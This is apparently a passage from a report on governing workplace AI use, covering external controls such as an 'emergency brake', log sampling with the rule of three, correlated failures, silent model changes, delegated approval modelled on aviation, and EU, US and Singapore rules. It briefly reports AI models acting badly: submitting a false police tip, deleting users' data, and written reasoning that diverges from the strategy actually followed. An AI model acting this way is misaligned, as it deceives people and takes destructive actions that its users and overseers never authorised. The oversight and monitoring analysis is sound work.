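The post followed several incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police murder case.

Nadella compares a model to an insider, such as an employee with access to important systems. A company checks its employees' identities, restricts their privileges and keeps logs even if it doesn't think they are malicious, because anyone can make a mistake and an attacker can take over anyone's account. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model: "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it."

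He lists seven principles, several of which concern independence. He says that no model should check its own work, no important outcome should depend on one model alone, and audits shouldn't rely on the model under review. He also wants records that people can read and nobody can alter, continuous testing of whole systems, and quick disclosure to anyone affected by a failure. The "emergency brake" means an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task.

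The comparison helps with everyday AI use because the controls don't depend on knowing what the user intends. A reviewer who can't predict what an employee will ask an agent to do can still decide that no agent may change the payroll. The comparison is also a reply to suppliers who argue that a model is safe because it passed its tests, since Lemkin and Yue lost data even though no malicious model was involved.

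An employee who misuses access, however, risks dismissal or prosecution, and colleagues may notice odd behaviour and ask about it. A company can't deter a model in this way, so it has to rely more on technical limits. An emergency brake helps only after someone notices the problem. Yue noticed and still had to reach the right computer, and nobody may be watching an automation that runs at night. A company should therefore make the brake available from any device and let the platform apply it automatically, for example when an agent suddenly deletes far more than usual.

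Customers also find it hard to separate a model from its controls when one supplier sells both. Microsoft sells Copilot and the software that manages it, and Anthropic provides both Claude Code and the classifier that checks it. A small company may have no practical alternative. It can still keep some control by setting the agent's permissions in its own mail, file and payment systems, which will block a forbidden action even if the supplier's check misses it.

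## Checking samples of use and adding up small risks

Permissions and spending limits stop an assistant from doing what the company has forbidden, but not from giving a wrong answer or taking a permitted action that does harm in a particular case. Someone has to review what happened to find those failures. This review is also the main check on self-service uses.

### What to record and who should read it

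To check a past use, a reviewer needs a log of the request, the documents the assistant retrieved, its answer and any actions it took. The log should also include the versions of the model and the assistant, the permissions at the time, and whether the user sent a draft unchanged or rewrote it. If someone made the assistant by copying a colleague's, the log should record which one they copied, so that a reviewer who finds a fault in one can look for it in the other.

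Reviewers should read a random sample of uses. Owners who choose their own examples will probably pick good ones, and complaints cover only the mistakes that users noticed. A random sample still misses shadow AI, because the company has no log of it.

The reviewers need different kinds of knowledge. A central reviewer can see that an assistant opened files it didn't need, but only someone who knows boilers can see that it gave the wrong pressure. Both kinds of reviewer will get tired. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the system. They also suggest including cases with known errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

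### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of all uses have a problem, and reviewers check n uses at random. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

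p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects they haven't seen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that planned to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added comparison groups to help judge whether the drug was responsible.

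After introducing advance approvals, the illustrative firm had 45 spare reviewer hours a week, enough for 300 checks of nine minutes each. Suppose it has 300 self-service tools and staff use each one 100 times a week. If all 300 checks find no problems, the upper bound on the problem rate is 3/300, or 1%, so up to 300 of the week's 30,000 uses could still have a problem.

The bound on the rate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of uses. If the firm grows to 3,000 such tools, 300 clean checks still give a bound of 1%, but 1% now means up to 3,000 problem uses a week. Combining checks from several weeks lowers the bound. With the original 300 tools, ten clean weeks give 3,000 checks and a bound of 0.1%, or at most 30 problem uses a week, provided nothing important changed during that time.

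*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. If reviewers notice only half of the problems in the sample, the bound doubles to 2%, or 600 uses. The firm can roughly estimate that share from the cases with planted errors.

A purely random draw would also miss about 37% of the tools in any week. If the firm instead checks one use of each tool each week, it will find any tool that fails every time, assuming the reviewer recognises the failure. A tool that fails one time in ten has a 10% chance of being caught in a week and a 65% chance over ten weeks.

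### Checking riskier tools more often

Suppose 40 of the 300 tools draft messages to customers and the other 260 help with internal notes. The customer tools are used 4,000 times a week and the internal ones 26,000 times. The firm doesn't know it, but 2% of the customer uses and 0.1% of the internal uses have a problem. The table compares two ways to divide the 300 checks.

| | In proportion to use | More on customer tools |
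|---|---|---|
| Checks on customer tools | 40 | 200 |
| Checks on internal tools | 260 | 100 |
| Problems found in an average week | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| If all checks are clean: upper bound for customer tools | 300 uses | 60 uses |
| If all checks are clean: upper bound for internal tools | 300 uses | 780 uses |

The second method finds nearly four times as many problems with the same work. The bounds come from applying the rule of three to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for age and gender groups in drug safety. If a bad customer message costs €1,000 and a bad internal note costs €10, the loss at the upper bounds falls from €303,000 a week to €67,800.

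In exchange, the firm knows less about its internal tools. It should still check some of them, because the sorting rule may have put a dangerous tool in the wrong group. It also has to weight the results by each group's share of use. Suppose reviewers find four problems in the 200 customer checks, a rate of 2%, and none in the 100 internal checks. Customer tools account for 4,000 of the 30,000 uses, so the estimated overall rate is 2% × 4,000/30,000, or about 0.27%. The unweighted rate of 4/300, or 1.3%, is too high because customer tools make up a larger share of the checks than of the uses.

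### When one fault reaches many tools

Aggregate risk is the risk from all uses together, including failures they share. Suppose each of the firm's 300 tools has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. The firm should expect an average of three failures a week. Shared causes of failure don't change that average, but they can make the number of failures vary more from week to week.

Suppose 300 tools each have a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(300 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.7. It rises to 300 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 30, if a single shared fault hits either every tool or none.

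| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a week | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 30 |
| Chance of a week with no failures | 5% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a week | about 0.1% | 1% |

A firm that can repair three tools a week may be unable to cope when a shared fault makes 300 fail at once. Until that happens, the tools look safer than they would if they failed independently, because the firm has a 59% chance of going a whole year without a shared failure. Sampling helps little, because checking 300 tools that all work or all fail together amounts to one observation. By the rule of three, the chance of a shared failure could still be nearly 6% a week after 52 weeks without one.

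Real tools lie between these extremes, but even a weak correlation matters. If the correlation between every pair of tools is 0.1, the standard deviation is already 9.6.

The most obvious connection between deployments is a shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the concern about sharing to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than separate, less consistent judgements would. In a firm, every department may sensibly choose the best available model, but a single fault in that model can then affect them all.

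Using several suppliers gives limited protection. If half of the 300 tools used a second model whose faults were unrelated to the first one's, the standard deviation would fall only from 30 to 21. The two models' faults would probably be related, which would make the reduction smaller. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

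*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

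Copied prompts connect tools in the same way. If a popular invoice assistant contains the instruction "treat undated invoices as paid", and 40 colleagues copy it, 41 tools contain the same mistake. Reviewers can find all 41 if an inventory records each tool's model, its data sources and the tool it was copied from. They can also use the inventory to identify components that deserve a full review because many tools depend on them.

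Small risks can also add up without any shared fault. Suppose self-service allows any tool with an expected loss below €100 a week. If each of the 300 tools has an expected loss of €90 a week, they all qualify, but their combined expected loss is €27,000 a week. An owner can also split a large use into several small ones that each pass. The firm therefore needs a limit on the total, perhaps by department or type of data, as well as a limit for each tool.

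Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one fault across many people, each for a modest amount. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes how an automated system treated averaged income estimates as people's exact income, then used them to claim debts. The system raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It used ordinary arithmetic rather than a language model, but a faulty prompt in a widely copied assistant could spread in much the same way.

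### Changes that nobody announces

A supplier can change the model behind all 300 tools without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software calls a model, for more than four months and found 37 likely changes at 29 of them.

Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or part of a word. It records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method tests whether their averages have shifted. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned these probabilities.

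Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that problem by looking only at the text. They search for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears. They easily found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

Neither method shows whether a change made the answers worse, and the first can detect changes too small for any user to notice. An alarm should therefore trigger the tools' regular tests, not a new review. Both methods need direct access to the model, which a company may not have if it only buys a finished office chatbot.

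Some faults affect only part of the traffic. The 2026 paper mentions problems with Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If all of the firm's tools had used that model, about 4,800 of the week's 30,000 uses might have been affected. Suppose one in 20 of those gave a visibly wrong answer. A random sample of 300 uses would contain two or three of them, probably from different tools, and they would look like unrelated mistakes unless someone compared them by model.

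Iyer's paper, published in July 2026, is about engineering teams that build and run agents. These teams usually manage change by recording what people alter. Iyer points out that this record may miss a supplier's update, drift in a connected tool or an agent's accumulated memory, and proposes a detector for such changes, with a named owner who can freeze the system.

One of Iyer's scenarios shows why the detector has to track more than the average. An assistant scores complaints for urgency from 0 to 1, and a spreadsheet sends everything above 0.7 to a manager. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the manager gets about 23 of every 1,000 complaints. After a silent update raises the standard deviation to 0.15, the manager gets about 91, even though the average is still 0.5. Restoring the old model would not undo anything the manager had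 already done about the extra complaints.

Iyer's proposal makes sense, but there is little evidence for it. Iyer scores three hypothetical kinds of team on how well they would detect, contain and assign responsibility for failures in 15 scenarios. The team that relies most on AI has poor coverage in five scenarios, and the other two have poor coverage in none. But Iyer assumed that the first team had no owners for certain parts of its system, and all five gaps disappear if those parts have owners. Three engineering managers recognised most of the scenarios, but that doesn't show how common the scenarios are.

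### How often to check, and what reopens a review

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on outside audits of leading AI developers, proposes matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour. Each approval would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or be downgraded if any of them changed materially.

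A company that only uses AI could apply the same idea like this:

| What can change | When to check | What sends the use back to review |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and company rules | Once or twice a year | Nobody owns the tool, or the rules no longer fit it |
| Instructions, data, permissions or audience | At every change | The new version no longer meets the conditions of its approval |
| The supplier's model | Every hour or every night, by software | The tests fail after a change |
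| What people use the tool for | Every week, by sampling | Requests fall outside the stated purpose |
| Harm or a near miss | When someone reports it | The same fault could affect this tool |

Only the fourth row would catch an employee using the boiler assistant for a colleague's sick note. The last row covers tools that share a component with the one that failed, even if they have had no incidents.

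On average, a change that happens at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks. Suppose a silent update introduces a fault into all 300 tools, and a test would catch it. With yearly tests, staff would use the faulty tools about 780,000 times before anyone found out. Monthly tests would cut that to about 64,000, and nightly tests to about 2,100.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification, so a company has to set its own threshold and adjust it with experience. If most reopened reviews find nothing wrong, the threshold is probably too low. If the weekly samples keep finding problems that no trigger caught, the threshold is too high or the company is watching the wrong things.

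### CENTRY, a model of changing risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that would continuously estimate an AI system's risk. It treats risk as a hidden quantity that software must infer from the system's behaviour, and divides it among the data, the hardware and the AI model, each with its own risk budget. CENTRY predicts the system's next response, measures how surprising the actual response is, estimates which component is responsible, and chooses a remedy if that component exceeds its budget. It then updates itself from its observations.

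The worked example is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident one without sources. The assistant gives the confident answer, which has a surprise of −ln(0.04), or 3.2. This is above the chosen threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation. It estimates a 97.7% probability that the data component's risk is elevated, compared with 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. It therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The predicted data risk falls to about 2%.

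Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers, and CENTRY has no experimental results. The November 2026 paper offers mathematical guarantees that hold only under their stated assumptions. One guarantee requires CENTRY to estimate the chance of exceeding a budget to within a known margin. If a 5% overall allowance for failure is spread evenly over three components and ten periods, each estimate has to stay below 0.17%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 1,800 observations without a failure, and the system might change before anyone had collected them.

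The surprise threshold would also take up a lot of staff time at the illustrative firm. If 4% of ordinary answers are of the unusual kind, CENTRY would flag 1,200 of the week's 30,000 uses, and checking them at nine minutes each would take 180 hours. The threshold would still miss an assistant that had always given the same wrong answer, because that answer would not be surprising. Banerjee and Raju make clear that surprise is not a measure of harm, and CENTRY calculates its risk ratings for every response, surprising or not. But the quality of those ratings is limited by the examples it learned from.

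CENTRY also models one system at a time, so it wouldn't add up risks across 300 tools. The idea of a risk budget is still useful for this. For example, the firm could set one for all the tools that depend on one supplier's model, and stop adding tools when their combined expected loss reached it.

### Approving plans, and authority that grows with evidence

An agent with a broad remit is hard to approve because nobody can list everything it will do. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute suggest two ways around this, both untested. A company could approve the agent's plans instead of the agent, or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more authority as evidence of good work accumulates.

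If the agent from the earlier example submits a plan to read 60 complaints, look up the orders and draft replies, an employee can judge it in a minute or two. But approving the written plan alone controls very little, because agents adapt as they work and, as Reid and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it follows.

The platform could enforce the approved plan by turning it into temporary permissions. The agent could read those 60 complaints and the matching orders and write drafts until the end of the day, but not send anything or issue a refund. If it needed to do more, it would have to submit a new plan. This works better for tasks with a clear end than for an agent that runs around the clock. Reviewing plans also takes time. If 30 agents each submit ten plans a week and each plan takes five minutes to review, the reviews would use 25 of the firm's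 45 spare hours.

One advantage of the apprentice approach is that ordinary work produces the evidence. While the agent only drafts replies, the employee's corrections show how often it is wrong. After enough good drafts, it might send routine replies after a delay, and later issue small refunds. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how long this should take. At 60 complaints a week, it takes five weeks to collect 300 replies without a serious mistake, which would support a claim that the rate of such mistakes is below 1%. A claim that it is below 0.1% requires 3,000 such replies, or 50 weeks.

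One agent would take 50 weeks to collect the 3,000 replies, and the model may change in that time. At Chutes, one of the providers tracked by Chauvin and colleagues (2025), endpoints changed about 0.8 times a year. At that rate, the chance of 50 weeks without a change is about 46%. Ten identical agents could collect the replies in five weeks, but they would share every fault.

An agent's good record on one task is much weaker evidence about a new task than an apprentice's would be. An apprentice is still the same person after a year, and how they handle letters tells an employer something about how they will handle refunds. Summer Yue found how little an agent's record can show when she moved hers from a test inbox to her real one. The record may also look too good if the employee has stopped reading the agent's drafts. The firm should therefore plant some errors in the drafts to check that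 the employee is reading them, widen the agent's authority one kind of action at a time, and reduce it automatically when the model changes.

Reid and colleagues add that nobody can punish an agent or hold it answerable, so it can't take on responsibility as a trained apprentice does. A person has to remain accountable at every stage.

Plans with enforced permissions seem the more useful of the two remedies now, because they limit the damage even if the reviewer has misjudged the agent. Accumulated evidence works best for frequent, reversible actions. It can't justify authority over rare, serious ones, because an agent that closes one customer account a month would take 25 years to close 300.

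### What reading the logs costs employees

Reading prompts is more intrusive than the computer scans discussed earlier, which didn't record what people typed. Employees ask chatbots about difficult colleagues, their own mistakes and sometimes their health. Their prompts also contain information about customers and others who never agreed to have a reviewer read it.

With 300 checks among 30,000 uses, each use has a 1% chance of selection. An employee who uses these tools 20 times a week has an 18% chance that someone reads at least one of their prompts in a given week, and can expect about ten readings a year. Checking riskier tools more often means that the people who use them have more of their prompts read. Someone who uses the customer tools 20 times a week has a 64% chance of a reading in a given week and can expect 52 a year, even if they have done nothing wrong.

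Some people will respond to sampling by moving to a personal account. The company then can no longer see the uses they most want to hide, so its samples show fewer problems. Protecting privacy therefore also helps the company get reliable evidence.

Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements for auditors that a company could adapt. One is the "clean team" used in mergers, which may read confidential material but takes no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. A company could have people outside the employee's line of management read the logs, on a system that doesn't let them copy anything, and forbid the use of their findings in performance reviews. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

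Each protection hides something from the reviewer. A summary may leave out the one sentence that shows the problem. If software removes names from the log, the reviewer may not notice that the assistant gave one customer's details to another, and can't ask the employee what the request was for. One solution is to store the names separately and have a second person release them only when the reviewer finds a possible problem.

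Deleting logs quickly also protects employees, but if the company keeps them for only two weeks, it can't trace who received bad answers from a fault that goes unnoticed for a month. It could delete the text of prompts early and keep a record of the tool, model version, time and actions for longer. That would be enough to find the affected users and ask them to check their work.

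## Who is responsible when a user starts the deployment

When a check shows that an assistant has given bad answers, someone has to decide whether to switch it off, and someone has to answer to the people who relied on it. A project team names these people before launch. When a user starts the deployment, the employee who wrote the assistant's instructions may be the only person who knows it exists.

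The person who may approve a use, the person who must monitor it, and the party that answers for any harm can all be different. A head of department might approve an agent that handles complaints and an employee might read its replies, but the company would still have to compensate a customer the agent misled. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 because the chatbot had described a refund rule wrongly.

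The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) further divides the work at companies that develop the most capable AI models into owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing the whole, and providing assurance. The code it interprets also requires these companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An employer could apply the same standard to its own staff, for example by giving employees who must "check all outputs" enough time to do so.

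### How aviation regulators delegate approval

Aviation has decades of experience with letting applicants grant their own approvals. A European aircraft maker can apply to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval as a design organisation. If EASA accepts its staff and procedures, the organisation may classify its own design changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that determines whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

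The maker has an interest in calling a change minor, just as an employee has an interest in calling an AI use low risk. EASA therefore first approves the procedure the maker uses to classify changes. The maker must also have engineers check each design independently of the people who produced it. EASA audits the maker and can restrict or revoke its approval.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates more, letting large manufacturers run units of their own employees who review designs, witness tests and certify on the FAA's behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, although in one sense they work for the regulator. Congress allows this partly because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself, the same shortage the illustrative firm faces.

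### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The US transportation department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500. Boeing had first presented the MCAS flight-control software as a small addition to an existing system that would act only in rare conditions. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did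 not.

The FAA decided how closely to review MCAS based on an early description. The system later became more dangerous, which should have triggered a proper reassessment but didn't.

A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes how a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft entered service with that weakness. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. So Boeing had people with the right expertise in this role, but some of them didn't feel free to use it.

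Delegation was not the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should continue with improvements. The investigations are better evidence of how delegation fails than of whether a regulator working alone would have caught the fault.

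Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and assign them an adviser from its staff. A manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including later changes. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

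The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA has also taken back authority it had delegated. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. The FAA could take the work back because its own inspectors were able to do it. A company that delegates all its AI reviews and disbands the central team would lose that option.

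### Who could approve AI uses inside a company

The aviation cases suggest four conditions for safe delegation. The person who approves a use must be competent to judge it and independent of those who want it. Someone else must audit that person's decisions and be able to withdraw the authority if the decisions are poor.

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough standing in the organisation to change the outcome. The Boeing engineer who asked about the sensor had the expertise but apparently lacked that standing.

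| | Competence | Independence | Audit and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows the task, but often not the technology | None | Easy on a company platform, nearly impossible on a personal account |
| Line manager | Knows what the team's work is for | Weak, because the manager also gains from faster work | Possible, but awkward if the manager is senior |
| Trained local reviewer | Learns the technology and already knows the department | Partial, if someone outside the department decides their pay | Easy, because the role is separate from their main job |

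Users meet the conditions only where competence hardly matters, for example when the platform has already removed every dangerous tool. Line managers can judge whether a task should involve AI at all, and can stop an employee from starting a questionable use. But a manager with a target to meet is in much the same position as Boeing's managers were, and has less technical help.

Local reviewers are the most promising choice. Suppose the illustrative firm trains 20 employees in different departments, and each spends two hours a week on quick reviews. If a review takes half an hour, they can handle all 80 of the firm's weekly quick reviews. The central team then spends four hours a week instead of 40 if it repeats one review in ten as a check. The departments take on the 40 hours of reviewing, so the firm has to release those 20 people from some of their usual duties.

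Each local reviewer would decide about 200 cases a year, and the central team would recheck 20 of them. If a reviewer wrongly approves one use in ten, the recheck has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of those mistakes. That is reasonable over a year but slow, so the firm should recheck more of a new reviewer's decisions in the first few months.

The central team should also protect reviewers by appointing them, contributing to their appraisals and letting them refer cases upwards without their own manager's permission. Reviewers may still find it hard to refuse a deployment when their colleagues are waiting for an answer.

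### An employee ranks job applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a manager in a European company has 40 applications for one job. She spends five minutes getting a general-purpose chatbot to rank them, then interviews the top ten. The EU AI Act treats systems intended for evaluating job applicants as high risk, but who has to comply depends on what the supplier has said about the chatbot.

The law distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses a system under its authority. Either can be a person or a company, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The manager is recruiting for her employer, so the employer is most naturally the deployer. If she used a personal account against company policy, the exception for personal activity would not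 apply, because recruitment is professional work. It is less clear whether the chatbot would then be under the company's authority.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that if the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them and the chatbot counts as high risk. Under the draft, excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many suppliers explicitly market their products for recruitment.

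If the supplier has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, a deployer that uses the system for recruitment becomes its provider instead. Under Article 25, this happens when a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high risk.

| How the supplier presents the chatbot | Who is the provider | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any work, or for recruitment | The supplier | A deployer's duties |
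| Recruitment clearly excluded | The employer, once it ranks applicants | A provider's duties as well |

The deployer's duties in Article 26 are manageable for a planned system, but someone who has just thought of a useful prompt is unlikely to carry out any of them. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

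A provider's duties are far heavier. LexBlog (2026) lists a risk management process, detailed technical documentation, an assessment that the system meets the law, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database, all before use. An employer could hardly produce technical documentation for a chatbot that another company built. In most cases Article 25 requires the original provider to help, for example by describing known failures and giving access for testing. But according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have a provider's duties but a weaker claim to the information it needs to meet them.

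A supplier can reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to prepare documents for a use it forbade. The employer's practical option is to prevent that use. LexBlog advises companies to combine a policy with technical controls so that they don't become providers by accident.

In the European Commission's view, the classification stays the same even if the manager read the applications herself and made the final choice, because human involvement doesn't alter the system's purpose. Splitting a large use into small ones doesn't avoid the classification either, because the draft treats linked systems as one if their combined result influences the decision. This would apply if one assistant extracted each applicant's qualifications and another scored them.

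There are exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. LexBlog reports that the draft exempts CV parsers and interview scheduling but treats tools that match or rank applicants as high risk. Under the exemption, the manager could therefore probably ask for a table of each applicant's previous jobs, but not for the ten best applicants. The two prompts might differ by only a few words, and an intake form whose only question is whether the assistant "helps with recruitment" would not distinguish them.

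These readings are provisional because the guidelines are a non-binding draft, published in May 2026, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25. It is unclear whether a single prompt "modifies" a system's purpose or whether that takes something more lasting, such as a saved assistant. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups fear the draft would classify too many general-purpose systems as high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) argues more broadly that companies must anticipate when a new use will bring new duties.

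### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU has postponed Articles 25 and 26, among other rules, to December 2027 for recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

Article 4, on AI literacy, does apply, but the same regulation weakened it. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI understood it sufficiently. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. EU lawmakers thought the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small ones. So the manager's employer must take some measures to help her understand AI, but need not ensure that she knows how reliable a chatbot's ranking is.

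The ban on certain AI practices has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, so the manager should not ask a chatbot to judge from video interviews who seems nervous.

Older laws apply too. Discrimination law covers a rejected applicant whether or not AI was involved. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's ranking of job applicants could count as a decision if a manager interviews its top ten without reading the other 30 applications.

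An employer therefore has a year before the main AI rules take effect, but using AI to rank applicants carries legal risk in the meantime. The employer could use that year to find out which staff already do this.

### Rules for US banks, US agencies and Singapore

The approach in SR 26-2 would suit everyday AI use, although the guidance excludes generative AI and agents. A bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. For an unimportant model, the bank may need only to record it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it important. This closely resembles a self-service tier with reassessment triggers. The guidance also covers aggregate risk, such as several models relying on the same data.

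The banking agencies' revised guidance on model risk management is looser than the 2011 version, which expected banks to review each model at least once a year and gave boards specific tasks. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the revised guidance sets no timetable and replaces the board's tasks with a general call for clear roles. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

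Because generative AI is excluded, a bank has detailed advice for a statistical model that predicts missed loan payments, but not for an employee's agent that reads loan files and drafts decisions. The bank still has to manage the agent under its general risk rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators involved, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents.

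US federal agencies have firmer rules for their own AI. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defined "high-impact" AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A ranking that determines who gets an interview for a government job would probably qualify. Agencies had a year to start testing such uses before deployment, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training their operators and giving those affected a way to appeal. An agency had to stop any use that did not comply, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

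The memorandum covers approval better than the EU Act does. It requires the impact assessment to include an independent review within the agency, and it requires someone to accept the risk explicitly. But an agency can apply these rules only to uses it knows about. If an official ranks applicants with the office chatbot, the inventory may list the chatbot only as a single consolidated entry, which wouldn't show that use.

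In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework for agentic AI. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before use, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI in its review of the field.

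The last of these mainly gives the organisation work to do, though it sounds like a way to pass risk to the user. The organisation should teach users what an agent can do, which data it can reach and whom to contact if it goes wrong. It should also train employees who build agents into their work, including practice in the basic skills they might otherwise forget. An organisation that skips these steps has a weak case for blaming the user afterwards.

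### What training can address

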